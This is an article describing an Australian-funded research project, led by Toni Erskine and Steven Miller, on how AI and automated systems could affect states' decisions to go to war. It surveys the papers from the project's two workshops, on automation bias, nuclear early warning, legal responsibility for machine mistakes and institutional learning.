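# Toni Erskine and Steven E. Miller's project on AI and decisions to go to war

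## The question, the funding and the first workshop, 2019 to 2023

"Anticipating the Future of War: AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making" is a research project on how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect a state's decision to start a war. Toni Erskine, Professor of International Politics at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, leads it, and Australia's Department of Defence paid for it. She and Steven E. Miller of Harvard University convened its two workshops and co-edited the two journal collections that followed, in 2024 and 2026. "Resort to force" in the title means a state's decision to begin a war or a military intervention. How the state then fights is a separate subject that already has a large literature.

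That literature mainly covers lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and software that recommends targets to commanders, such as the systems Israel has used in Gaza. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) focus on an earlier stage, when leaders are still deliberating over whether to go to war. They describe this shift as "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

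Lawyers and philosophers both divide the rules of war into two sets. *Jus ad bellum* covers the legal and moral rules on when a state may go to war. Its main legal source is the United Nations Charter of 1945, which prohibits states from using force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the UN Security Council has authorised it. *Jus in bello* covers how a state may fight once a war has begun. Its legal rules are known as international humanitarian law, much of which is in the Geneva Conventions, and they include a ban on attacking civilians. A state can break one set of rules and still follow the other. A program that identifies a building as an enemy command post raises a question under *jus in bello*. If a program instead estimates, say, an 80 per cent chance that a neighbour will invade this week, the question falls under *jus ad bellum*, because a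 government might treat the estimate as grounds for striking first. Even if lawyers approved every weapon in an arsenal as accurate and discriminate, they would not have answered that second question.

### Two routes into the decision

Erskine and Miller consider only technology that already exists and leave aside the prospect of a machine that outgrows human control. They see two ways this technology could affect the decision to go to war.

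The first is automated self-defence, in which a system detects an apparent attack and responds without waiting for a human decision. Cyber operations are the usual example. An attack on a computer network can do its damage before ministers or generals hear of it, so a state might program its defences to strike back at once and disable the attacking machines. If the counter-strike is serious enough to count as a use of force in law, the state has resorted to force even though nobody decided to do so at the time. Much of the legal argument about this route is over how far the earlier decision to build the system and switch it on can substitute for a decision made at the time of the attack.

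Along the second route, decision-support systems give predictions or recommendations to people who make the final decision. Erskine and Miller cite reports that Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, has tested machine learning as a way to anticipate military aggression by adversaries, and that Silicon Valley contractors working with US special forces did something similar to predict Taliban attacks. These precedents are thin, because the United States was already at war with the Taliban and neither report shows a head of government consulting a model on whether to begin a war. Erskine and Miller accept that AI currently influences such decisions indirectly, through intelligence analysts who use it and pass their work up to decision-makers, but they call direct use inevitable.

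### Earlier work on AI and the resort to force

The project had few predecessors. In a note to the introduction of their first collection, *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Erskine and Miller list three exceptions to what they regard as general neglect of the subject.

The oldest is a law article, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, which later writers usually date to 2019, the year of the journal volume. Ashley Deeks teaches law at the University of Virginia; Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray were at the University of Essex. Deeks (2018) announced the article on the Lawfare website in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, where she wrote that she and her co-authors believed it to be the first project on the subject. She borrowed a scenario from a *New York Times* blog in which Estonian and Russian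 border patrols meet, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, the Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and within a second both robots have opened fire, leaving a dozen people dead or injured. The blog was about autonomous weapons, but Deeks used the story to show how machines could bring two states into an armed conflict that neither government had decided on.

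The three lawyers asked how states were likely to use machine learning in deciding on force, what legal problems would arise, and what precautions states should take beforehand. Much of their answer concerns the law of self-defence. Many states and scholars accept that a state may use force shortly before an attack lands, but only if the need is "instant, overwhelming", as an 1842 formula puts it, and leaves no time to deliberate. A government in that position has to judge whether, for instance, the movement of missile launchers will end in an attack. Machine learning might estimate the probability, and might help the government compare the damage the state would suffer if it waited and the attack came with the damage it would cause if it struck a rival who had never meant to attack. Deeks and colleagues observed that health officials routinely make such calculations, and doubted that political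 and military leaders do the same before a war. They were also unsure that enough accurate data existed to train a predictive model, since older records are hard to find and often not electronic.

The lawyers identified three areas in which machine learning would make the existing law harder to apply. The first was automated self-defence. Armed forces already had automatic systems, but these were mostly fixed and only stopped incoming threats, whereas a learning system might draw on all of a state's forces and launch counter-attacks. The second was the quality of machine analysis and the willingness of officials to overrule it. The third was explanation. Governments have often been unwilling to give their reasons for using force, and with machine learning they might be unable to. But the lawyers also thought a state could account for its decision better than it can now if it programmed the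 algorithm to set out its reasons.

The second forerunner was *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research institute in the United States, reported on a wargame whose players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a crisis. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines, which suggests that handing over control can itself work as a threat. One exploratory game about conventional weapons can show that a chain of events is possible, but it provides little evidence of how probable it is. The RAND team recommended more games with other scenarios.

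Political scientists supplied the third. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) pointed out how little research there was on whether AI changes military decision-making. Lin-Greenberg also presented related findings at the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, from survey experiments on US national security practitioners. The use of AI by friendly forces and by rival forces both significantly affected the choices these practitioners made in a hypothetical crisis between states. On that evidence, AI could influence a decision to go to war even if leaders don't use it themselves, because they interpret a rival's action differently when they believe AI played a part in it. Neither of the two routes quite covers this kind of influence.

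### The grant and the contributors

Erskine is the project's chief investigator. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' profile *Professor Toni Erskine*, she has previously studied whether formal organisations such as states can bear moral responsibility, and she is sceptical that AI systems could ever do so. Miller directs the International Security Program at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs and edits the journal *International Security*.

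In their 2024 introduction, Erskine and Miller thank the Australian Department of Defence for a two-year Strategic Policy Grant. The department awards these grants in an annual open competition, for independent research that can inform its policy and stimulate public debate, and limits each project to three years. The Australian National University's register lists a project called *AI, Automated Systems, and Future Use-of-Force Decision Making*, running from 10 June 2022 to 31 July 2025, with plans for two two-day workshops and a one-day policy roundtable. The entry does not include the funder, investigator or sum, but the plan closely matches what Erskine went on to do, so this is very probably the same grant under an earlier title. Applicants to the program's 2026 round requested $66.5 million across 199 applications, an average of about $334,000, which gives a rough idea of the grant's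 likely size.

The project's own documents give inconsistent dates. Erskine dates it from 2022 to 2025 in her final report, while the organisers of Williams and Assaad's 2025 seminar *Technology and tactics* gave 2023 to 2025, though both describe it as lasting two and a half years. Activity continued after the grant, with a panel at the June 2026 conference of the British International Studies Association (BISA) that its organisers described as marking the final stage.

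Erskine's 2025 policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, lists 22 researchers, including herself and Miller. Eight work in Australia, six in the United States, three in Britain, two in Germany, and one each in Canada, Denmark and Japan. Their fields are political science, international relations, law, computer science, philosophy, sociology, psychology, engineering and mathematics. Most hold university posts, but the list also includes people from the US Army War College, the Lowy Institute (a Sydney think tank) and LinkedIn. Deeks and Osonde Osoba had written forerunners of the project, Osoba as a co-author of the RAND study. Nobody on the list works in China or Russia, which is a real limit for a project partly about how rival governments read one another's intentions, though an understandable one given the project's funders.

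### The workshop of June 2023 and its four complications

The first workshop took place at ANU on 29 and 30 June 2023. The second workshop and the policy roundtable followed in July 2024. Erskine and Miller built the 2023 meeting around four "complications", their term for problems they expected AI to bring into decisions on war. They asked each contributor to take one risk or opportunity, in automated self-defence or in decision support, and to work out how governments might reduce the risk or use the opportunity. Contributors were free to conclude that a complication was overstated, and some did.

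#### Lost human judgement

The first complication concerns deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing a rival that it would meet a damaging response. A rival's estimate of that response rests on assumptions about how resolute people are, how they judge a situation and when they will hold back. Those assumptions may no longer hold if a machine produces or recommends the response. Erskine and Miller feared two effects. Automated systems act faster than any person can, which leaves both sides less time to reconsider. The systems also seem likely to misread human signals, such as a sign that the other side wants to step back. Either effect could escalate a crisis that human leaders would have contained.

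The RAND wargame supports the point about speed. The point about signals has less evidence behind it, because the RAND team offered it as a probable implication and did not observe it in play. People also misread signals, so it matters whether AI does so more often, and nobody has measured the two error rates.

#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the human tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. It matters most for decision-support systems, where the safeguard is supposed to be a "human in the loop", a person who must decide before any action is taken. This provides little protection if that person habitually follows the recommendation. Erskine and Miller expected errors to pass unnoticed and officials to lose skills they no longer practised, including moral judgement, a loss that the philosopher Shannon Vallor had named "moral deskilling". They also warned that officials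 might come to see the machine as responsible for the choice.

The bias is well documented, but the studies that Erskine and Miller cite come from general research on people working with automated aids. A cabinet considering war has advisers, factions and often several days to decide. It was still an open question in 2023 whether the bias persists in such a setting, or grows worse because the pressure is higher.

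#### Algorithmic opacity

Algorithmic opacity is the difficulty of finding out how a machine-learning system reached its output. Such a system derives patterns from data instead of following rules written by programmers, and even specialists struggle to interpret those patterns. Erskine and Miller connected this with legitimacy. A government that goes to war owes a justification to its own citizens and to other states, and the UN Charter obliges it to report any act of self-defence to the Security Council. A report that a model had put the risk of attack very high, with no explanation of why, would be a poor justification.

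Governments already keep much of their intelligence secret, so the public might notice little difference. The newer difficulty, which Deeks and her co-authors had described, arises inside the government when a leader wants to question a recommendation and no one in the room can answer.

#### Effects on organisations

Information from a sensor or an intercepted message passes through agencies, military staffs and committees before it reaches a head of government. Scholars of international relations call the ways such bodies regularly go wrong "pathologies". In the 2024 introduction, Erskine and Miller thought AI would probably worsen these pathologies by distorting decision processes and disrupting chains of command. Erskine's 2025 wording of this complication also allows for improvement: AI would affect organisational structures and chains of command, "whether degrading or enhancing" the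 decisions that came out of them.

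## The first collection: twelve papers on risks and benefits, 2023 to 2024

The papers from the 2023 workshop appeared in June 2024 as a special issue of the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* (volume 78, number 2), with an introduction by Erskine and Miller and twelve articles. Most are about ten pages long, and they argue from law, theory and history without reporting experiments. The contributors disagree about how much good AI could do in a decision on war, most directly when nuclear weapons are involved.

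### Delegating the start of a war to a machine

Ashley Deeks returned to automated self-defence in *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, where she asked whether a leader may lawfully hand over the decision to use force. The speed of some attacks makes this tempting. A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course, so a government may have only minutes between detection and impact. Deeks calls conflict at this speed "hyperwar". In an interview for UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she gave two examples. A state might let its nuclear command system determine when an attack is imminent and launch in response. Or it might let its cyber defences respond to an attack on a military base by triggering code, hidden beforehand in the attacker's systems, that causes physical damage.

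Deeks suggests that a leader who switches on such a system has in effect delegated the decision to start a war. US presidents have long delegated decisions of this kind to people. Eisenhower authorized seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the military conduct offensive cyber operations without presidential approval.

Under US law, a president could give a machine this authority only if the president held the power to use force and could delegate it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but according to *Delegating War Powers* (2024), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, presidents fought every major US war of the last sixty years under authority that Congress had delegated to them. Presidents also claim their own power to repel sudden attacks, and an automated defence would mostly depend on that power.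 A federal statute lets presidents assign functions to department heads and other Senate-confirmed officials. A machine is not an official, so a president would have to claim an inherent power to delegate to it, treat it as a tool of an official, or ask Congress for a new law.

Deeks had already described the problems with delegating to people in a longer article, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*. Voters find it harder to hold anyone accountable, the person who receives the power may not act as the president intended, and junior officials tend to be less alert to wider foreign policy concerns. Delegating to a machine would make some of these problems worse, since nobody can dismiss or court-martial it. Deeks wants Congress to legislate for strong oversight, but presidents often classify their delegations, and she found that Congress, and sometimes the president, did not know about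 all the delegations in force. She later called the combination of official secrecy and AI a "double black box", which Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja discussed in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University went further in her paper for the collection, doubting that AI-supported decisions on war are compatible with democratic legitimacy at all.

One could reply to Deeks that a president who sets the conditions in advance has made the decision personally, much like a commander who orders a minefield. This is convincing for a fixed rule, such as firing at any missile on course for the capital, but much less so if the system has to judge whether ambiguous activity amounts to an imminent attack. In that case, the president has left the hardest part of the decision to the system.

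States also seem unlikely to automate the most dangerous decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, and that the danger is AI making people more likely to choose war. In 2022 the United States declared that humans would remain in the loop for every decision on nuclear use. However, Erskine and Miller cite reports that Russia still has Perimeter, a "dead hand" launch system inherited from the Soviet Union. Deeks's problem seems more likely to arise first in cyber defence, because time pressure is at least as great there and a single mistake would usually do less harm.

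### Two views of AI in a nuclear crisis

Benjamin Zala, now at Monash University, examined how AI could affect states' incentives to use nuclear weapons first. His article for the collection began as a seminar, *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023). Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a reason to use them first, and a rival that knows this has a reason to strike even sooner.

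Zala argues that precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons, which he groups together as strategic non-nuclear weapons, increasingly affect the nuclear balance. This change has little to do with AI, but it makes deterrence more fragile and signals in a crisis harder to read. For example, a state could use conventional missiles to attack a rival's nuclear forces. Zala therefore wants governments to assess the risks of AI in these weapons as well as in nuclear launch orders.

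He then describes two ways AI could raise the incentive to strike first. The first is automation, when a state removes people from the decision to use a nuclear or strategic non-nuclear weapon. In a crisis, each government can usually hope that the other will hesitate. If it believes that the other has left the decision to a machine, waiting becomes more dangerous. The second is AI-assisted early warning, where a person still decides but relies on a machine's assessment of the threat. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. Zala worries about losing this sort of human caution. Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen shares this worry and argues that fast, inflexible and falsely confident systems would dull leaders' "tragic imagination", their sense that violence is unpredictable and that they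 themselves may be wrong.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning could also give leaders more time to decide, which could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Earlier detection adds minutes, but a leader who receives a confident assessment may not use them to check it. Which effect matters more depends on how often the system raises false alarms and how leaders respond, and there is no public record of AI-assisted warning in a real nuclear crisis to judge from.

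Zala does see some stabilising uses for AI. Software that detects anomalies could make a state more confident that its second-strike forces would survive, and could help inspectors verify arms control agreements. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, also treats this confidence as decisive, arguing that the more of it a nuclear state has, the less likely it is to integrate AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. If he is right, states with small or vulnerable arsenals are the most worrying.

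Marcus Holmes of William & Mary and Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham are more hopeful. Their argument begins with the security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations. A state takes a step to protect itself, a rival sees it as a threat and arms in response, and both end up less secure. A leader with "security dilemma sensibility" considers, before concluding that a rival is preparing to attack, that the rival may be acting out of fear and that the leader's own actions may have contributed to that fear.

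Holmes and Wheeler think AI could prompt that question and search historical and current data for patterns that analysts miss. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises their view that AI offers an unemotional perspective and could help leaders work out an adversary's various motives. They accept that a machine feels neither fear nor trust, and partly for that reason they want it to complement human judgement, not replace it. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, makes a broader case for "human-AI cognitive teaming", which she thinks could strengthen leaders' memory, attention, planning and self-control.

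Holmes and Wheeler test the idea with thought experiments about two historical crises. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. American leaders saw an aggressive move, but Soviet leaders also feared another invasion of Cuba after the failed US-backed landing of 1961, and resented American missiles in Turkey. An AI system that presented those facts alongside the photographs of the missile sites might have helped President Kennedy's advisers consider a defensive motive earlier. The second crisis is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials feared it was cover for a real attack, though historians still dispute how close the two sides came to war.

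These cases show why security dilemma sensibility matters, but they are weaker evidence that AI would provide it. We know what Soviet leaders feared from archives and memoirs that appeared later. In 1983 much of the best evidence came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Without his reports, a model given only the movements of Soviet forces might just as easily have classified a frightened adversary as one about to attack.

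The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Zala, Holmes and Wheeler all oppose removing people from nuclear decisions, and all see some uses for AI that would make a crisis safer. But Zala expects AI to weaken the caution of the people it informs, while Holmes and Wheeler think AI could strengthen it. Some of this disagreement comes from the different tasks they consider. Zala is concerned with missile warnings, which leave minutes for a decision, whereas Holmes and Wheeler are concerned with interpreting an adversary's motives, which can take days. The Cuban crisis lasted thirteen days. A government could limit what it uses AI-assisted warning data for, as Zala recommends in Erskine's policy report, and still use AI to challenge its own reading of a rival. Holmes and Wheeler come closer to Zala's view when they warn that leaders who rely too heavily on data may neglect the face-to-face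 contact through which trust develops.

### Erskine's two risks to restraint

Erskine's paper, *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), is about how decision-support systems affect norms of restraint, the shared international expectations that limit when states use force. She argues that relying on these systems could weaken states' adherence to the norms in two ways, even if leaders still believe in the norms.

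Erskine calls one of these risks "misplaced responsibility". When a government consults a system that gives advice much as a human adviser would, leaders and citizens may come to regard it as an agent that can answer for its advice. The leaders may then feel less bound to exercise restraint, because the duty seems to lie partly with the machine, and going to war becomes easier to accept. Erskine considers this view of the machine mistaken, because today's systems work by statistical inference and lack the understanding, self-reflection and judgement that a responsible agent needs. In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) sets out the background theory, which distinguishes individual human beings, institutions such as states, and "synthetic" agents. Mitja Sienknecht of the European University Viadrina proposes "proxy responsibility" to fill the gap in responsibility that remains when nobody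 can sensibly blame the machine. It would assign responsibility for the machine's actions to people in the political, military and economic structures around it.

The risk of "predicted permissibility" arises from the machine's output. To judge whether a war is permissible, leaders have to estimate whether an attack is coming, whether anything short of force could stop it, whether force would do more harm than good, and whether it has a reasonable chance of success. Reasonable people can disagree on each. A machine-learning system produces what Erskine describes as a data-driven guess, but it may arrive as a single figure or recommendation. Leaders then treat the guess as knowledge and stop considering alternatives, even though the question should have stayed open, and war looks more permissible than it is. If states do this repeatedly, she argues, they weaken the norms as well as misjudging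 particular cases.

Suppose a government's system puts the chance that a neighbour will invade within ten days at 85 per cent. The defence minister tells the cabinet that the system has found an attack to be imminent, and the cabinet approves air strikes on the neighbour's bases. Nobody has lied, and the forecast may be sound, but the ministers needed to know more than the likelihood of an invasion. The forecast doesn't show whether a private warning, an appeal to the Security Council or extra troops at the border would make an invasion less likely, so the ministers cannot know that force was necessary. It also doesn't compare the deaths the strikes would cause with those they might prevent. There is a 15 per cent chance that no invasion was coming, in which case the government has started the war. If the ministers later defend themselves by saying that the system identified the threat, they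 are wrongly shifting responsibility for their decision onto the system.

The 85 per cent could also be the share of past attacks that the system detected in testing. If an attack comes in one week out of a hundred and the system raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks, then over 10,000 weeks it would flag 85 of the 100 weeks with an attack and 495 of the 9,900 without one. Only 85 of its 580 alarms, about 15 per cent, would be correct. A minister who hears "85 per cent" in a briefing could easily mistake the detection rate for the probability of an attack.

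One objection is that leaders can also mistake intelligence estimates made by people for facts, and blame their advisers afterwards. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They were wrong, and the government used their judgement to justify the 2003 invasion.

Erskine's argument has a good answer on responsibility, because an analyst can explain a judgement, resign over its misuse and take some of the blame, while a machine can do none of this in a morally meaningful way. Its answer on certainty is only partial. The 2002 estimate included written dissents that a careful reader could have followed up, and a single model output may not include any. But a government could require its system to show rival forecasts and their margins of error, so the false certainty comes partly from design. Erskine accepts this when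 she recommends building in warnings about a system's limits.

The 2024 paper does not settle the empirical question of whether leaders defer more to machines than to analysts. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide some evidence in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries. This suggests training may help, although cadets are not heads of government and identifying a target is a much simpler task than deciding whether to go to war.

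Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This supports Erskine's argument, since a forecasting system with an excellent record might be the one ministers are least inclined to question when it fails. Distrust can also do harm. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

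Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, proposes "experts-in-the-loop", meaning senior officers and intelligence specialists who know the subject, rather than technicians who know the software. Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Sienknecht would start earlier, by training the developers of military AI in ethics and in how armed forces will use their systems. Osonde Osoba is more sceptical, concluding from a comparison with other stable complex systems that efforts to prevent deskilling or make algorithms transparent may be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

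The last step of Erskine's argument, that bad decisions weaken norms, has the least support. States have violated and reinterpreted the rules on the use of force many times without AI, so AI's effect would be hard to isolate. Showing it would require cases in which governments openly justified force by citing an AI forecast and other governments accepted the justification.

### Large language models in intelligence analysis

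Intelligence analysts have usually shaped a forecast before it reaches a cabinet. In *Tell Me What You Don’t Know* (2024), Sarah Logan of ANU examines what happens when those analysts rely on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to generate new text. Logan argues that intelligence work already suffers from two shortages and that language models would make both worse.

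One problem is a shortage of information. Adversaries hide what matters most, and using language models also makes intelligence agencies depend on private companies, which dominate the collection of the data needed to build them. According to Logan, these companies have few commercial reasons to cooperate with the agencies. An agency therefore cannot easily gather enough data for its own model, and if it buys data, it cannot easily check whether they are credible or whether an outsider has tampered with them.

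The other shortage is epistemic, meaning that it limits what analysts can know from their material. Even if an agency had plenty of training data, much of it would come from the internet and most of it would be in English. Such data is a poor basis for judging the intentions of, say, a military leadership that argues in another language and publishes little of its thinking. Analysts may not notice how thin the evidence is when an answer is fluent. Logan also thinks Western democracies are at a disadvantage because authoritarian governments can more easily obtain online data from private companies under their own laws.

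Her point about commercial incentives has dated quickly. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so leading developers now have a strong reason to work with the national security agencies of at least one Western state. Agencies also have less need to train a model from scratch. They can run a downloadable model on their own secure networks and supply it with classified documents, in any language, when an analyst asks a question. But they still depend on companies, because they usually cannot inspect all the data used to train a finished model.

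In *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, Dover writes that the field's problem was once too little data and is now too much, and that analysts are increasingly employed to find the machine's mistakes. He considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries, which supports Logan's concern about tampering. According to an article in the CIA's own journal (CIA, 2026), earlier technology mostly gave analysts more material and processed it faster, while people still did the reasoning. Generative AI can also propose hypotheses and construct narratives, so its errors can enter at the stage where analysts decide what the evidence means.

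More public data will not reveal an adversary's decision to attack if that decision exists only in a few people's heads or in documents that no agency has obtained. Censorship also makes Logan's comparison with authoritarian states less one-sided. China and Russia may find it easier to demand data from companies, but they censor what their citizens write, so models trained on that text will learn from a record with large gaps.

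## Studies from the second workshop: trust, machine error and institutions, 2024 to 2026

The project held its second workshop on 23 and 24 July 2024. The resulting papers form "AI and the Decision to Go to War", a special issue of the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*. The issue has thirteen research articles and an introduction by Erskine and Miller. The introduction appeared online on 26 January 2026. Several contributors to the first collection returned. Most of the articles again argue from law, philosophy or theory, but one reports an experiment.

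### What makes officers trust AI

Officers who accept everything a decision-support system produces create danger, but the system is useless if they ignore it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what affects senior US officers' willingness to rely on AI. In October 2023 he surveyed officers attending the US Army War College, where he works, and the Naval War College.

He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate a series of descriptions whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one raises or lowers the rating on average. This is more informative than asking officers whether precision matters to them, since nearly all would probably say yes.

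Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. Lushenko varied nine features:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- the system's precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of friendly troops saved
- the contribution to the mission's success
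- the regulation that applied (none, domestic or international)
- which other countries used the technology

Each officer rated nine such scenarios from one ("strong distrust") to five ("strong trust"), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one. He describes the sample as small and elite. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55, and the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group.

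Officers' average trust rose with precision, from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.62 for substantially precise ones and 0.70 for the most precise. In the regression, moving from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. Officers trusted AI 0.07 more for intelligence collection than for strikes. They trusted it 0.05 more for protecting troops than for strikes, but the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. They preferred systems that left people some control, and they weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. International regulation increased their trust, and officers who thought Congress should approve military AI trusted it more.

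These ratings measure stated trust. No officer had to act on a machine's advice or decide whether to begin a war, and the scenario described a war that had already started. Lushenko thinks the results carry over to strategic decisions because senior officers connect tactics with strategy, and because a British study found that officers weighed similar considerations at every level. But he also cites research in which service members distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, which is a reason to doubt that the ratings would be the same for strategic decisions.

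The survey also can't show whether the trust was justified. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko warns that too little trust can slow the approval of targets and affect the outcome of a war, while in his article he accepts that trust may amount to over-reliance. To tell too little trust from over-reliance, a researcher would have to compare people's trust with the system's performance, as Kahn and colleagues did with the West Point cadets. This would be very difficult for a system that forecasts wars because there are so few wars to test it on, and officers who rely on precision to guide them would have little sound information about it.

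### When a machine uses force by mistake

In the first collection, Ashley Deeks asked whether a leader may delegate the start of a war to a machine. She now considers when a state is legally responsible for such a machine's mistakes. She imagines three accidents involving armed autonomous underwater vehicles that a state has deployed to defend itself.

In the case of the flawed system, two foreign warships are lawfully crossing State A's coastal waters. A's vehicles malfunction, classify the ships as an imminent threat and sink them. In the case of the poisoned system, State B has secretly corrupted the data A used to train its vehicles. The vehicles mistake a State C cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers for a naval vessel about to attack, and fire missiles at the ship and at a naval centre on C's territory. In the case of competing systems, A's vehicles and B's trigger each other.

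International law has not settled how to treat these cases. On a strict reading of the UN Charter, a state that fires when there is no attack breaks the law, however careful it was. Deeks tentatively favours a more lenient test, under which a state avoids responsibility if its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable given what it knew at the time. There is little state practice to go on. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a mistaken belief in an attack might not make a state responsible, and several other governments, including those of Britain, France and Germany, seemed to agree.

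Since a machine has no honest beliefs, the test must apply to the state that built and deployed it. Deeks expects a reasonable state to train the system on enough good data, test it under realistic conditions and review whether it complies with the law on how wars are fought. She also wants the state to require very high confidence in the system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it and run it against a rival system before deployment. If governments think these measures go beyond what is reasonable, she wants them to adopt a stricter standard of "abundance of caution".

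The competing systems show how the test would work. A's vehicles detect B's just outside A's territorial sea and move closer, using active sonar to collect information. B's vehicles jam the sonar, as B trained them to do. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots near its source. B's vehicles defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they launch missiles and sink A's vehicles.

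A human crew would probably have understood the warning shot as a chance to back off. Erskine and Miller attribute the escalation partly to the machine's failure to recognise this signal. B's commanders made no decision during the encounter, so B can't defend itself by citing what they believed at the time. The legal question is whether a reasonable state would have deployed vehicles that could not distinguish a warning from an attack. Both states had tested their systems in conditions they considered realistic, but neither had anticipated a meeting with another unmanned system. Deeks says a reasonable state would keep that possibility in mind, so B would probably fail her test. A would also have to explain why its vehicles opened fire in response to jamming.

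The lenient test was meant for commanders who have seconds to respond and may excusably get it wrong. The designers of an autonomous system have months or years, so their mistakes are much harder to excuse, which is a good argument for the stricter standard. But a rule of automatic responsibility would also punish a state for errors that no reasonable testing could have caught, including some planted by a rival. Deeks adds that if states agree on the rules beforehand, the victim of an accident may respond more predictably and be less likely to retaliate. The victim would first have to believe the attacking state's claim that it was an accident.

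Two other papers deal with escalation. Luba Zatsepina argues that AI would bring speed, opacity and bias into nuclear decisions and so undermine the assumption that fear of mutual destruction keeps leaders cautious. Williams and Assaad expect decision-support systems to add complexity through their many interacting parts, their software and their pace of change.

### How a state might lose its ability to learn

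Toni Erskine had already argued that decision-support systems could weaken restraint through misplaced responsibility and predicted permissibility. She and Jenny Davis now add a slower process, "institutional atrophy", in which a state that relies on AI loses its ability to learn from its own conduct.

They use "learning" to mean that a state reviews what it did and then changes its rules, procedures or culture, so that the change outlasts the officials who made it. Their example is Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which Gordon Brown announced in 2009. In 2016 it concluded that Britain had joined the 2003 invasion before peaceful options had run out and when Saddam Hussein posed no imminent threat. The government then reviewed how its national security bodies handle information and advice.

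Erskine and Davis expect AI to enter a government's deliberations at many points, until it becomes an inseparable part of them. They think this would change the organisation in four ways. New systems would disrupt, at least for a time, the committees and chains of command through which a state reviews its decisions. Opaque outputs would hide the reasons for a decision from anyone who later investigated it. Deference to computers would become official practice, for instance if a ministry cut the time allowed for checking a forecast. Because models learn from past data, they would favour what states have done before and make new approaches harder to see.

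A state changed in these ways would struggle to work out why it had fought an unjust war. Criticism from other states would then be less likely to lead to reform, and the state would be less likely to show restraint the next time. If many states changed in the same ways, their shared norms would begin to weaken.

Erskine and Davis have the best evidence for their starting points, which are the opacity of machine learning, its dependence on past data, and automation bias. Psychologists have found this bias in individuals and, in some studies, in teams. The claims that an entire state can acquire it and that AI would make a government more resistant to change are conjecture. Erskine and Davis support their claim that AI disrupts existing structures partly with statements by Rhombus Power, which wants governments to reorganise their decision-making around data and has a commercial interest in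 their doing so. The two present their account as a preliminary framework for others to test.

The link between learning and restraint is also uncertain. The Iraq Inquiry shows that a state can examine its own decision to go to war, but not that Britain has been more restrained since, and Erskine and Davis don't claim that it has. They argue that a state can't adopt a norm as its own without learning, though learning alone isn't enough. Even if they are right, a government that has learned nothing may still hold back because it fears sanctions or defeat.

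AI would arguably also make a later inquiry easier, because officials could store a model's inputs and run it again with different ones, which nobody can do with a minister's memory. Erskine and Davis reply that a stored output gives only the appearance of transparency if nobody can explain how the model produced it. But investigators would also want to know who saw the output, what advisers said about its reliability and whether anyone objected. Ordinary minutes can record this if officials still hold the meetings and write them up.

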